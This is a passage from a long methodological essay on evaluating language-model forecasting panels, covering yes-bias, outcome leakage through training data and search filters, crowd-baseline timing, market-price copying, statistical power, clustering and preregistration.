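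Those are high failure rates for what was then a strong reasoning model, but they don't show a tendency to say yes. The measure doesn't record the direction of the error, so forecasts of 0.65 and 0.55 get the same score of about 0.04 as forecasts of 0.45 and 0.35. Averaging p + q − 1 over the same pairs would show whether the errors tend toward yes.

Passing the test doesn't make a model accurate either, since a model that always answers 50% passes every time. Among the forecasters Paleka and colleagues tested, those with larger violations on negated pairs tended to have worse Brier scores on the forecasting-site questions (correlation 0.60) but better ones on the news questions (−0.36). They also built a forecaster that adjusted GPT-4o-mini's answers to make them consistent. It violated the negation rule less often but didn't reliably forecast better.

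The idea that AI forecasters lean toward yes goes back to *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024), the study mentioned at the start. The 12 models' average forecast was 57%, but only 14 of the 31 questions (45%) resolved yes. The paper compares this with acquiescence bias, people's tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content.

The evidence for this was weaker than it appeared. Schoenegger and colleagues report a test statistic of 86 for the difference between the average forecast and 50%. That number fits a test against zero, and a test against 50% would give about 11. Even 11 is too high, because it treats 1,007 forecasts on the same 31 questions as independent. With so few questions, chance alone could typically move the share that resolved yes by up to nine percentage points, so the 12-point gap between the average forecast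 and that share isn't conclusive. The study also didn't ask the questions in negated form, so it couldn't distinguish a tendency to say yes from an expectation of change.

Later results add evidence that models lean toward yes. Spiro's three models also overstated the probability of yes, in a test with many more questions. In Turtel and colleagues' study, only 28.5% of the test questions resolved yes, and the trained versions gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained model did. Reduced bias was also the largest estimated contributor to the improvement under all five scoring rules. The untrained model had probably been overstating the probability of yes, and training on outcomes seems to have corrected much of that. Neither study asked its questions in both original and reversed form, so it is unclear whether the models were reacting to the wording or overestimating how often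 events happen.

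## What the models and the crowd could know, and when

Every test so far assumes that the forecasters didn't know the outcome. If the models have already seen it, their leaked knowledge looks just like shared insight.

Leakage on a small share of questions can make a panel appear to have real insight. Suppose the crowd gives 0.60 to each of 100 questions, and 60 resolve yes. The panel knows nothing more than the crowd, except that it has seen the outcomes of 20 questions, 12 of which resolved yes. It answers 0.99 or 0.01 on those and repeats the crowd's 0.60 on the rest. The panel's Brier score is 0.192, compared with the crowd's 0.240. The shared-departure regression gives the panel's departures a weight of 1.02, about what it would give if they came from real insight and were the right size.

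### How outcomes reach the models

The outcome may be in a model's training data. Developers usually state a knowledge cutoff, but Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that the training data may still include later events. They asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year, and it reported no meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. That answer may have been a guess, because in October newspapers had discussed a possible November visit.

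A model's release date is a safer limit on what it could know, unless the developer later adds news to its system prompt. Telling a model to ignore what it knows isn't a substitute for such a limit. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested nine models on 477 competition questions and found that these instructions didn't reproduce the performance of models that couldn't have known the answers. The two conditions used different questions, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap.

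Models that search the web can find the outcome of a resolved question. Many retrospective tests rely on a search engine's date filter to hide later pages. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked these filters on about 390 resolved Metaculus questions, using each question's opening date as the cutoff. Google still returned at least one page that directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions, and DuckDuckGo did so for 55%.

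Some pages had changed since publication. A missile database from 2017 listed launches through 2023, and a 2016 article had a sidebar with news of a launch in December 2023. Other pages carried the wrong date. A page can also reveal an answer by leaving something out. One question asked whether there would be a war between the United States and Iran by 2024, and a CNN timeline of conflict between the two countries ran to 2025 without mentioning one, so the answer was almost certainly no.

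El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect on forecasts by testing gpt-oss-120b on 93 questions for which Google had returned the answer. Its Brier score was 0.242 with only clean pages and 0.244 with no pages, but 0.108 with only pages that strongly pointed to the answer or revealed it outright. Ordinary searches would probably have a smaller effect, because they mix a few leaked pages with dozens of clean ones. But models that use the same search engine may well find the same leaked page, which could make the whole panel unanimous.

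Stricter filters reduce leaks but don't eliminate them. In *OracleProto* (2026), 1.37% of 10,000 search results that had passed a filter still contained a fact from after the cutoff. If these leaks were spread at random, a model that read 50 results per question would see at least one on about half of the questions. Many of the leaked facts are presumably irrelevant to the answer, so the share of compromised forecasts should be lower than that.

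*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a system that also checks the model's reasoning. It splits the reasoning into claims, checks when each became known, and makes the model try again if any became known too late. This can catch a model that mentions a later event, but may miss one whose memory of the outcome affects only the probability it gives.

Search engines can also leak information through their choice of old pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. A filter that looks for later facts wouldn't catch this, because the pages may contain none.

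The question can also give away the answer. Suppose a 2025 test of resolved questions includes one from 2021 that asks whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows the date of the test can deduce that the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one widely used dataset had resolved early and required no forecasting.

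Questions written from news reports after the event are another problem, because reporters mostly cover things that happened. One such question asks whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which hardly anyone would have thought to ask beforehand.

Background text written or edited later can leak information in the same way. Spiro collected the questions after they resolved and included each one's background description in his prompts. He says the prompts contained no resolution information. But if someone had added news to a description while the question was open, the prompts would have included it.

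### Fifteen models and 254 questions

In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Igor Douven examined how much training-data leakage affects comparisons between models. He asked 15 models to forecast 208 questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market, and told them to rely only on their training knowledge. The questions had resolved between June 2024 and March 2026, and the latest training cutoff was August 2025. For a clean set, Douven took the 48 questions that had resolved after 1 September 2025 and added 46 new ones. This gave him 94 clean questions and 254 overall.

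Ten of the models were cloud models, which run on their developers' servers, and five were smaller models that Douven ran locally. He averaged the forecasts within each group.

| Brier score of the average forecast | 208 original questions | 94 clean questions |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud models | 0.254 | 0.312 |
| Local models | 0.345 | 0.340 |
| How much worse the local models scored | 35.8% | 8.9% |

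The gap shrank almost entirely because the cloud models did worse on the clean questions. Leakage would produce this pattern, since most of the cloud models had later cutoffs and could have been trained on more of the outcomes. The local models' score barely changed, which suggests the clean questions weren't much harder. The gap was 13.4% on the 48 clean questions from the original set alone.

The same pattern holds for individual models. For 11 models, some questions had resolved before the model's cutoff, and all 11 were more accurate on those questions than on later ones, by 5 to 26 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 70% of the 156 questions whose outcomes it could have seen and on 44% of the other 52.

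Leakage may not explain the whole change, because a model with a later cutoff has also been trained on more legitimate evidence from the months before an event. On the clean questions, cloud and local models both did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. Neither group could forecast these questions well from memory, so the small gap between them doesn't show that cloud models reason no better than local ones.

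The ranking of individual models also changed, with a rank correlation of only 0.53 between the original and clean questions. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth, and LLaMA 3.1 8B rose from 14th to sixth. Some of this change is probably due to chance, and Douven considers 94 questions too few for a stable ranking.

Leakage also makes it harder to interpret the paper's finding that learned weights favor models with less correlated errors. Douven fitted the weights on the 160 older questions and tested them on the 94 clean ones, where a logistic regression had a Brier score of 0.241, compared with 0.313 for a simple average of the models. But some models may have seen the answers to many of the older questions, so their weights could partly reflect when their training ended.

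Douven argues that training on contaminated questions puts the learned weights at a disadvantage in the clean test. This is a reasonable defense of the weights' accuracy, but it doesn't show that they identify models with complementary knowledge. With only 15 models, the correlation of 0.48 between a model's weight and the independence of its errors is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.07). Because the weighted forecast's Brier score of 0.241 is only slightly better than the 0.25 earned by always forecasting 50%, much of the gain over simple averaging may have come from moving overconfident forecasts toward 50%.

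### A filter that keeps the failures

Excluding questions by date can remove most of a dataset. Spiro instead looked for signs of leakage in the forecasts and removed the 154 questions that all three models got right with more than 95% confidence. Those questions were also easy for people. A bigger problem is that the filter removes confident successes but keeps confident failures.

Suppose a panel gives 97% on each of 100 questions, none of them leaked, and 95 resolve yes. A perfectly calibrated panel would have at least five failures about 18% of the time, so these are good forecasts. If every model gave more than 95% on every question, the filter removes all 95 successes and leaves only the five failures. The last row of the table assumes that the crowd gave 90% on every question.

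| | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 | 5 |
| Share resolving yes | 95% | 0% |
| Panel's Brier score | 0.048 | 0.941 |
| Weight on the panel's departure from the crowd | 0.71 | −12.9 |

The filter has turned a well-calibrated panel with useful insight into one that seems disastrously biased.

In Spiro's data, the filter raised the models' Brier scores from 0.161–0.183 to 0.212–0.248. Some of the published scores are slightly lower than his description of the filter implies. Removing 154 nearly perfect forecasts should have raised GPT-4o's score to about 0.25 and Claude's to about 0.22, but he reports 0.242 and 0.212.

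Spiro also concludes that leaked questions don't drive his raw error correlation, because the filter barely changed it. But the filter kept every confident error that the models shared, so the small change doesn't show what the correlation would have been without leakage.

Researchers should exclude questions by date, never by whether the models were correct. For a panel, the safest approach is to give every model the same questions and use only those whose answers became public after the newest model's release. The date a site formally resolved a question isn't good enough, since newspapers may have reported the answer weeks earlier.

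Selecting resolved questions before their deadline can also skew the sample. Suppose 100 questions are about whether something will happen by 31 December, and 30 will eventually resolve yes. By October, 20 may already have resolved yes, but hardly any will have resolved no, because the events still have time to happen. If an analyst used only the resolved questions, nearly all the answers would be yes, and a panel biased toward yes would look excellent. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be verified by the time of the test.

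### Matching the crowd's date to the models'

The crowd's forecast should come from the date the models' information ends. That is the forecast date for models that search the web and the training cutoff for models that work from memory.

In a hypothetical set of 200 questions, the panel and the crowd have the same information on 1 June. Both give a probability of 0.70 to half of the questions and 0.30 to the other half, and both are calibrated. On 1 May, before any news, the crowd gave 0.50 to every question. By 20 June, further news has moved the crowd's forecasts to either 0.90 or 0.10, and they are still calibrated. An analyst compares the panel's 1 June forecasts with the crowd's forecasts from each of the three dates.

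| Date of crowd forecast | Crowd's Brier score | Panel's Brier score | Weight on the panel's departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May | 0.25 | 0.21 | 1 |
| 1 June | 0.21 | 0.21 | No departures to test |
| 20 June | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0 |

The panel had more news than the crowd had in May and less than the crowd had on 20 June. It therefore seems to have valuable insight when compared with the May crowd forecast. Its departures from the 20 June forecast carry no information, so they count as shared bias. Both results come only from the difference in news, and the panel has neither special insight nor a bias.

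Market prices can become more accurate in just ten days. On 3,175 ForecastBench questions, *The copier line* reports a Brier score of 0.0767 for the market price on the day forecasts were due and 0.0843 for the price ten days earlier. The difference of 0.0076 is almost half the superforecasters' lead of 0.017 over the market. ForecastBench shows forecasters the older price but compares them with the newer one, so a panel that copied the price it saw would seem worse than the market.

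Douven's questions covered a longer period, so the date of the market price made a bigger difference. Manifold's closing prices had a Brier score of 0.098, and the 15 models' average forecast had a score of 0.266. For a fairer comparison, Douven looked up the last market price before each model's cutoff. The prices from August 2025 scored about 0.13, and those from September 2024 scored 0.204. Even with matched dates, every model's Brier score was between 1.6 and 2.6 times the market's.

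This matching doesn't work well for the newest models. About 155 of the 208 questions had resolved before those models' cutoffs, so their "matched" price was the closing price, and the models could have seen the outcomes. The four models with cutoffs in September 2024 are a better test, because only 27 questions had resolved by then. These models' Brier scores were still 1.6 to 1.9 times the market's, so the market's advantage doesn't come only from later information.

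When the models in a panel have different cutoffs, the strictest test of insight compares their forecasts with the price at the latest cutoff. If the panel's differences from that price still predict outcomes, an outdated price is unlikely to be the reason.

### Agreement by copying the market

Models may also agree because they have all read the same market price. Suppose two models each form a forecast by giving 80% weight to the price and 20% to their own estimate. If their estimates are uncorrelated with each other and with the price, but vary as much as the price does, the two forecasts will have a correlation of 0.94.

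Subtracting the price from each forecast doesn't solve this problem. The differences still have a correlation of 0.5, because the same price is subtracted from both. Comparing only questions with the same price brings the correlation down to zero.

ForecastBench measured how much the price helps by running its own models on the same questions with and without it. *The copier line* reports the results on the Brier Index, where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. The models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so most of their apparent skill came from the price. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored higher, at 70.9.

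Some outside entries also stay very close to the market. For one anonymous entry in the top 30, 67% of forecasts were within half a percentage point of the price. *The copier line* cautions that this resemblance doesn't prove copying, since the entrants don't publish their prompts.

If a model exactly copies the price that the analyst uses as the baseline, it never departs from the baseline and gets no credit in the shared-departure regression. When Alur and colleagues combined the AIA Forecaster with prices from heavily traded markets, the best mix gave the forecaster about a third of the weight, which suggests that it did more than copy. But if a model copies a newer price than the analyst's baseline, the copying will look like insight.

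One solution, which Paleka and colleagues recommend for ambitious benchmarks, is to show every model the market price and measure how much each improves on it. A model that copies the price then gets no credit, but the results no longer show what the models would have forecast on their own.

### Retrospective tests and live tournaments

In a live test, models forecast events that haven't happened yet, so they can't have seen the outcomes. But researchers have to wait for results and can't repeat the test. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) notes that a fair comparison of two trading agents also requires running both on the same days. Retrospective tests give results immediately. For example, *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) offers 287 questions with known outcomes and limits the agents to material published before each forecast date.

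*FinForesight* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested AI research systems on financial forecasts in China, the United States and Hong Kong. The forecasts covered events from before the models' training cutoffs, later events that had already resolved, and events that were still open. In most comparisons, the systems scored higher on events from before the cutoff than on resolved events from after it, as expected if outcomes had leaked into the training data.

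Stricter controls on the search results brought the systems' scores on resolved events from after the cutoff closer to their live scores. The strictest control used a language model to reject any page that contained later information or whose timing was unclear. Liu and colleagues tested 22 combinations of model and software, with overall scores between 0.56 and 0.71, so leakage that raised one system's score by even 0.03 could change its rank.

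The controls probably removed some leakage, but the remaining gap doesn't measure how much was left, because the live events came from a later period and may have been easier or harder to forecast. The tasks included price targets and rankings of shares, so the result may not carry over to yes/no questions.

Recent live results show that AI systems can forecast well without access to outcomes. In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs finished second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* concludes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions.

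Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) is more cautious and likens such tournaments to exhibition matches. Its author works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, so he has no obvious reason to play down the results. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to ForecastBench's reliance on superforecasters' predictions from 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is fair, since the superforecasters and the newer AI systems forecast different questions.

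The tournament results also don't validate other systems' scores in retrospective tests. The best evidence would come from running the same systems in both tournaments and retrospective tests on similar questions, but few studies other than *FinForesight* have done this.

If the models in a live tournament can read the crowd's forecast, the tournament also can't show whether a panel's agreement reflects insight beyond the crowd's. To test that, researchers would need to save each model's forecast, the crowd's forecast at the same hour and every page the models read. They could then check which models had seen a crowd forecast and, once the questions resolved, whether the panel was right when it differed from the crowd.

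## How many resolved questions are needed, and in what order to analyse them

An analyst can't separate insight from bias if too few questions have resolved, even if the forecasts were carefully saved. Under plausible assumptions, the analyst needs about 780 unrelated questions to detect a modest amount of shared insight, and more if several questions depend on the same event.

### The standard error of the weight

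The shared-departure regression predicts the crowd's error on each question, y − c, from the panel's departure, d = m − c. Suppose that y − c = a + bd + e, where e is the part of the crowd's error that the departure doesn't explain. The least-squares estimate of b then misses the true value by

Σ(d − d̄)e / Σ(d − d̄)²

where d̄ is the average departure and the sums run over all the questions. If the e's are unrelated across questions and have a standard deviation of σ, the numerator has a variance of σ² × Σ(d − d̄)². Dividing this by the square of the denominator leaves σ²/Σ(d − d̄)². With n questions and departures of standard deviation s, the remaining sum is about ns², so the standard error is

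SE(b) = σ/(s√n)

With σ = 0.45, s = 0.15 and 100 questions, the standard error is 0.45/(0.15 × 10) = 0.30. An estimate of 0.3 would have a 95% interval from −0.29 to 0.89, so the panel's departures could point the wrong way or deserve almost full weight.

For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the true weight must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. The significance threshold is 1.96 standard errors from zero, and the true weight must be another 0.84 beyond it for four in five estimates to exceed the threshold. Detecting a true weight of 0.3 therefore requires a standard error of 0.107, which takes about 780 questions.

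So many questions are needed because the effect is small. A weight of 0.3 on departures of this size improves the crowd's Brier score by only 0.3² × 0.15² ≈ 0.002. Detecting the same effect by comparing the Brier scores of the crowd and the best mix would take about 3,100 questions, because the average improvement is half as many standard errors from zero as the estimated weight is.

The assumed σ of 0.45 fits a crowd with a Brier score of about 0.20, like the market prices in *ForecastGym*. The Metaculus community's score of 0.084 in Spiro's data implies a σ of 0.29, which would reduce the number of questions needed to about 330. But a panel may also depart less from a more accurate crowd. If s fell from 0.15 to 0.10 as a result, the number needed would rise to about 730.

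### How large the published question sets are

The table applies the same assumptions to five published question sets. None of these studies was designed to estimate the weight on a shared departure, so the last two columns show only what their sample sizes would allow.

| Study | Questions | What it tested | Standard error of b | Chance of detecting a weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoenegger and colleagues | 31 | Models' median against a human crowd | 0.54 | 9% |
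| *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* | 94 clean | Ways of combining forecasts, and leakage | 0.31 | 16% |
| *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* | 113 | Which models to combine | 0.28 | 19% |
| Schneider and Schramm | 202 | Discussion between models | 0.21 | 30% |
| Spiro | 568 | Correlation of models' errors | 0.13 | 66% |

Small samples also exaggerate the effects they detect. With 94 questions, an estimate has to be above 0.61 to be significantly positive, so any such result would be at least twice the true weight of 0.3.

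The same number of forecasting questions can be enough for one comparison and too few for another. Schneider and Schramm compared each group's forecasts before and after discussion on the same question. In the groups of different models with shared evidence, the standard deviation across questions was about 0.6 for log loss but 0.117 for the change in log loss. This paired comparison would need about 270 questions to detect the groups' improvement of 0.020 with 80% power. It would take nearly 15,000 if the scores before and after discussion came from separate sets of questions.

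Published power calculations can be wrong too. In his study of whether AI had influenced the Metaculus community, Spiro estimated a coefficient of 0.023 with a standard error of 0.025 from 179 questions. He reports 23% power to detect an effect of that size and says about 500 questions would give 80%. But 500 questions would reduce the standard error only to 0.015, which gives about 46% power. Reaching 80% with his one-sided test would take about 1,300 questions.

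Larger collections of resolved questions are available. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) uses 1,646 market questions from ForecastBench's archive, each with a crowd forecast saved before the question resolved. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) samples 3,000 questions from more than 600,000 resolved Polymarket markets. But a new panel can't use most old questions, because their outcomes were public before its newest model was released.

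### Questions about the same event

Suppose the analyst asks whether the Tarrow Bridge will reopen by 30 June, whether it will reopen by 31 July, and whether buses will cross it before September. If inspectors find a crack in a pier, all three questions probably resolve no. A panel that was too optimistic about the bridge will be wrong on all three, but the analyst will have learned about only one bridge.

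Prediction markets contain many such groups. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026), a study of possible insider trading on Polymarket, lists 32 markets that come from eight cases. Twelve of the markets concern the United States and Venezuela, and six concern the United States and Iran.

This dependence multiplies the required number of questions by a factor called the design effect. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives Leslie Kish's formula for it, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations per cluster and ρ is the correlation within clusters. With three questions per event and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6, which raises the requirement from 780 questions to about 1,250, covering roughly 420 events.

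For the weight b, the relevant ρ is the correlation of the products (d − d̄)e between questions about the same event. If departures and unexplained errors are unrelated, this is roughly the correlation of the departures times the correlation of the errors, so correlations of 0.6 and 0.5 would give 0.3. Clustering therefore increases the standard error most when the panel departs in the same direction on every question about an event, and hardly changes it when the departures within an event are unrelated to each other.

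A correlation of 0.3 is plausible, judging by other tests of language models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compares ordinary standard errors with clustered ones, which allow for correlation between related questions. On 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the clustered standard error was 1.88 times as large as the ordinary one. That is a design effect of about 3.5, which implies a within-problem correlation of about 0.28. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times as large.

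An analyst can allow for clustering by resampling whole events, a method called the cluster or block bootstrap. Each repetition draws 420 events at random from the original 420, with replacement, keeps every question about each event drawn, and estimates b again. The middle 95% of the estimates from a few thousand repetitions form the interval. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, recommends this method or cluster-robust standard errors when several markets concern one election.

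Repeated forecasts on one question need the same treatment. Judging by their published scores, Alur and colleagues appear to have kept the AIA Forecaster's five forecasts on each of 322 markets together when they estimated its weight. The standard-error formula gives an interval for that weight about 0.15 wide with 1,610 unrelated forecasts and about 0.34 wide with 322. The published interval, from 0.12 to 0.47, is 0.35 wide.

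Neither the bootstrap nor clustered standard errors work well with few events. *GYROval* cites about 50 clusters as the standard minimum. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against confidence intervals based on the normal distribution with fewer than a few hundred data points. For clustered questions, it favors a Bayesian model that estimates each cluster's effect directly. Its objection matters for a set of 94 questions, but much less for one with 420 events.

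### Pairs that share a model

Correlations between pairs of models are also not independent observations, because the pairs share models. In a panel of five models, each model belongs to four of the ten pairs. Suppose one model has a within-outcome correlation of 0.2 with each of the others, and all the other pairs have correlations of 0.6. The average is 0.44, and dropping that one model raises it to 0.6. Treating the ten pairs as independent would hide how much the average depends on a single model.

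Tieman and Markou dealt with this by resampling their 38 models instead of the 703 pairs those models formed. In each of 2,000 repetitions, they drew 38 models with replacement and formed all the pairs among them, excluding pairs of a model with itself. All of a model's pairs were therefore duplicated if it was drawn twice and dropped if it was not drawn. The resulting intervals show how much the findings depend on which models were in the study. But this method holds the questions fixed, so generalizing to new questions also requires resampling the events.

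This method needs many models. With Spiro's three, two thirds of the random draws would contain only two different models, which leaves one distinct pair. Another ninth would contain only one model and therefore no pair. *GYROval* reports that when 11 to 20 models serve as the clusters, tests that should give false positives 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time. For a small panel, it is more honest to report every pair and describe the result as a finding about those particular models.

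### Why more models can't replace more questions

Adding models to a panel doesn't add outcomes, because every model's forecast on a question is scored against the same one. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* asked 15 models about 94 clean questions, which makes 1,410 requests for forecasts but only 94 outcomes. Getting more outcomes means waiting for more events, and waiting for hundreds of them is much harder than adding ten models.

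Adding models helps only by making the panel's average less noisy. In the earlier example, the informative part of the departure had a standard deviation of 0.10, and each model added noise with a standard deviation of 0.20. The table shows how many unrelated questions give an 80% chance of detecting this information when σ is 0.45.

| Models in the panel | All noise independent | Half the noise variance shared | All noise shared |
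|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 795 | 795 | 795 |
| 5 | 286 | 540 | 795 |
| Unlimited | 159 | 477 | 795 |

Using five models instead of one greatly reduces the number of questions needed if the models' noise is independent. Even then, adding more models can't reduce the number below 159, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the outcomes. If the models share all their noise, adding models doesn't reduce the number at all. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* makes a similar point about accuracy with 28 hypothetical models of equal skill. Moderately correlated errors reduce the expected gain from averaging to about 50%, and strongly correlated errors reduce it to between 20% and 30%.

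The gain from asking the same model again has an even lower limit. In one of Miller's examples, answers are either right or wrong and the questions range evenly in difficulty from impossible to trivial. Answering each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third. Unlimited repetition cuts it by only two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

### Random seeds and shared prompts

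How researchers run the models can also make errors on unrelated questions correlated. A language model picks its words partly at random, using numbers from a generator that starts from a value called a seed. In July 2026, Ali's *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* reported what happens when many questions share a seed or a prompt.

Ali had small open models answer the same benchmark questions 30 to 100 times and recorded which answers were right on each pass. Ali then tested whether a large group of questions tended to be answered right or wrong on the same passes, which would push the largest eigenvalue of the correlations between questions above the range expected from chance. In 12 runs where every answer had its own seed, no eigenvalue exceeded that range.

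In another run, all the questions in a pass shared one seed, and the largest eigenvalue was 10.0, compared with a chance limit of 2.7. The shared random numbers had pushed the model toward the same answer letter on many questions. Passes that favored B did better on questions where B was correct and worse on the others. These gains and losses canceled out, so the number of correct answers per pass looked normal and would not have revealed the problem.

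Sharing prompts across questions had a similar effect. In two runs, Ali put the same five solved examples before every question in a pass and changed the examples between passes. The largest eigenvalue again exceeded the chance limit. It was 4.8 against a limit of 3.9 for one model, and 11.3 against a limit of 6.9 for the other. The second model had partly copied the letters of the example answers.

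The 12 clean runs don't rule out smaller effects. In simulations where only nine questions shared a factor, the test detected it at most a quarter of the time. Ali also studied multiple-choice and mathematics questions, not forecasts. A forecasting prompt whose example answers are all high could plausibly raise a model's forecasts on every question in a run. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that different versions of a prompt made answers from the same run err together.

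Ali advises giving every sampled answer its own seed. A forecasting study can also choose the prompt's examples or wording at random for each answer, so that their effects average out across questions. Using one fixed prompt avoids differences between runs, but any effect of that prompt is then present in every forecast, and repeating the runs can't reveal it. Miller also warns against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, just to make answers more stable. A model that would answer yes 60% of the time may then answer yes every time, which hides its uncertainty without improving its accuracy.

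A single model can create what looks like a pattern across a whole panel. Ali compared 24 models and found that one small model, which answered A in 81% of its replies, accounted for much of the strongest pattern beyond overall skill. A weaker pattern disappeared when Ali kept only one model from each group of close relatives, such as successive versions of the same size. Forecasting studies should therefore repeat their main analysis with each model left out in turn and avoid counting near-duplicates as separate panel members.

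### What to fix before the questions resolve

An analyst who has seen the outcomes can choose among several crowd baselines, two scales and many subsets of questions. Even if none of the panel's departures carries any information, five independent tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of producing at least one significant result. Preregistration, which means publishing a dated plan before the outcomes are known, prevents the analyst from reporting only the version that gave a significant result.

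The plan should list the questions, or a rule for choosing them, and specify how to handle questions that resolve ambiguously. It also needs the models' exact versions, settings and prompts, and the source and hour of the crowd forecast. *Foresight Arena* uses the midpoint between Polymarket's buying and selling prices at the deadline for submitting forecasts, so nobody can pick a more convenient price later. Researchers should also publish a dated copy of the forecasts, or at least a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change.

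The analyst should also group the questions by event in advance, putting together those that a single piece of news could settle. The plan should then specify one main test, the smallest weight that would matter, and a fixed number of events. The number needs to be fixed because checking the results at five evenly spaced points, and stopping once they are significant, raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 14%.

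An analysis with several main tests needs a correction for multiple testing. Holm's method, one of two that the software package *evalci* (2026) offers, first compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. Schneider and Schramm ran four main comparisons without a correction, and only one was significant, with a p-value of 0.017. Holm's threshold for that result is 0.0125, so it would not be significant after the correction.

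Simulation gives a more reliable sample size than the formula, because yes/no outcomes vary more when the crowd forecast is near 50%. The analyst takes crowd forecasts (c) and panel departures (d) from a pilot study, assumes a true weight such as 0.3, and draws artificial outcomes with probability c + 0.3d, keeping outcomes within the same event correlated. The power is the share of simulated studies that detect the weight.

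Waiting for enough questions to resolve may be the hardest part. The 1,646 ForecastBench questions resolved over nine quarters, or roughly 180 per quarter. At that rate, collecting 1,250 new ones would take almost two years, and developers would probably have replaced every model in the panel by then. Using questions from several platforms would shorten the wait, as long as the analyst groups questions about the same event across platforms.

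### The order of analysis

Once the questions resolve, the analyst uses dates alone to exclude those whose answers were public too early. The analyst then estimates the weight on the panel's shared departure from the crowd's forecast, giving that forecast its own coefficient and resampling events to get an interval. This is the first estimate because it directly tests whether the panel's forecasts contained information that the crowd's didn't.

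The agreement test comes next, and it needs more data. In a simplified version, the analyst splits the questions into a half where the models agreed closely and a half where they didn't, then estimates b in each. If departures vary equally in both halves, the difference between the two estimates has twice the standard error of b from the full set. Detecting a difference of 0.3 would take about 3,100 unrelated questions, or about 5,000 with the design effect of 1.6, so most studies will have to report this result as exploratory. At the same stage, the analyst estimates the within-outcome correlation, holding question difficulty fixed, to measure how redundant the models are.

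Latent models such as the BIN model should come last, because they rely on more assumptions than the other tests and produce estimates even when the data are insufficient to tell whether b is positive. An analyst who starts with them may try to explain an effect that doesn't exist.

A weight near zero is evidence of bias only if its interval is narrow. Suppose the plan sets 0.2 as the smallest useful weight. If the true weight is zero, about 1,760 unrelated questions give an 80% chance that the whole interval falls below 0.2. With the same clustering, about 2,800 are needed. Showing that a panel has nothing useful to add can therefore take more than twice as many questions as detecting a weight of 0.3.

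The table uses that threshold and assumes that the analyst has dealt with leakage and matched the dates of the forecasts.

| 95% interval for the weight b | Other estimates | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely above 0 | Still above 0 after adding a base rate | Shared insight, exaggerated if the interval is also entirely below 1 |
| Entirely above 0 | Within-outcome correlation near 1 with difficulty held fixed | Shared insight with redundancy: one model would do almost as well as the panel |
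| Entirely below 0 | Still below 0 after adding a base rate | Shared bias that points away from the outcome |
| Includes 0, entirely below 0.2 | Any | Shared bias in the sense of no useful information |
| Includes both 0 and 0.2 | Within-outcome correlation near 1 with difficulty held fixed | Redundancy, but undecided between insight and bias |
| Includes both 0 and 0.2 | Low or uncertain within-outcome correlation | Undecided |
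| Far outside the range from 0 to 1 | Base rate predicts the crowd's errors | Probable bias that people and models share |
| Too wide to use because the panel barely departs from the crowd | Any | Undecided, since people and models may share an error |
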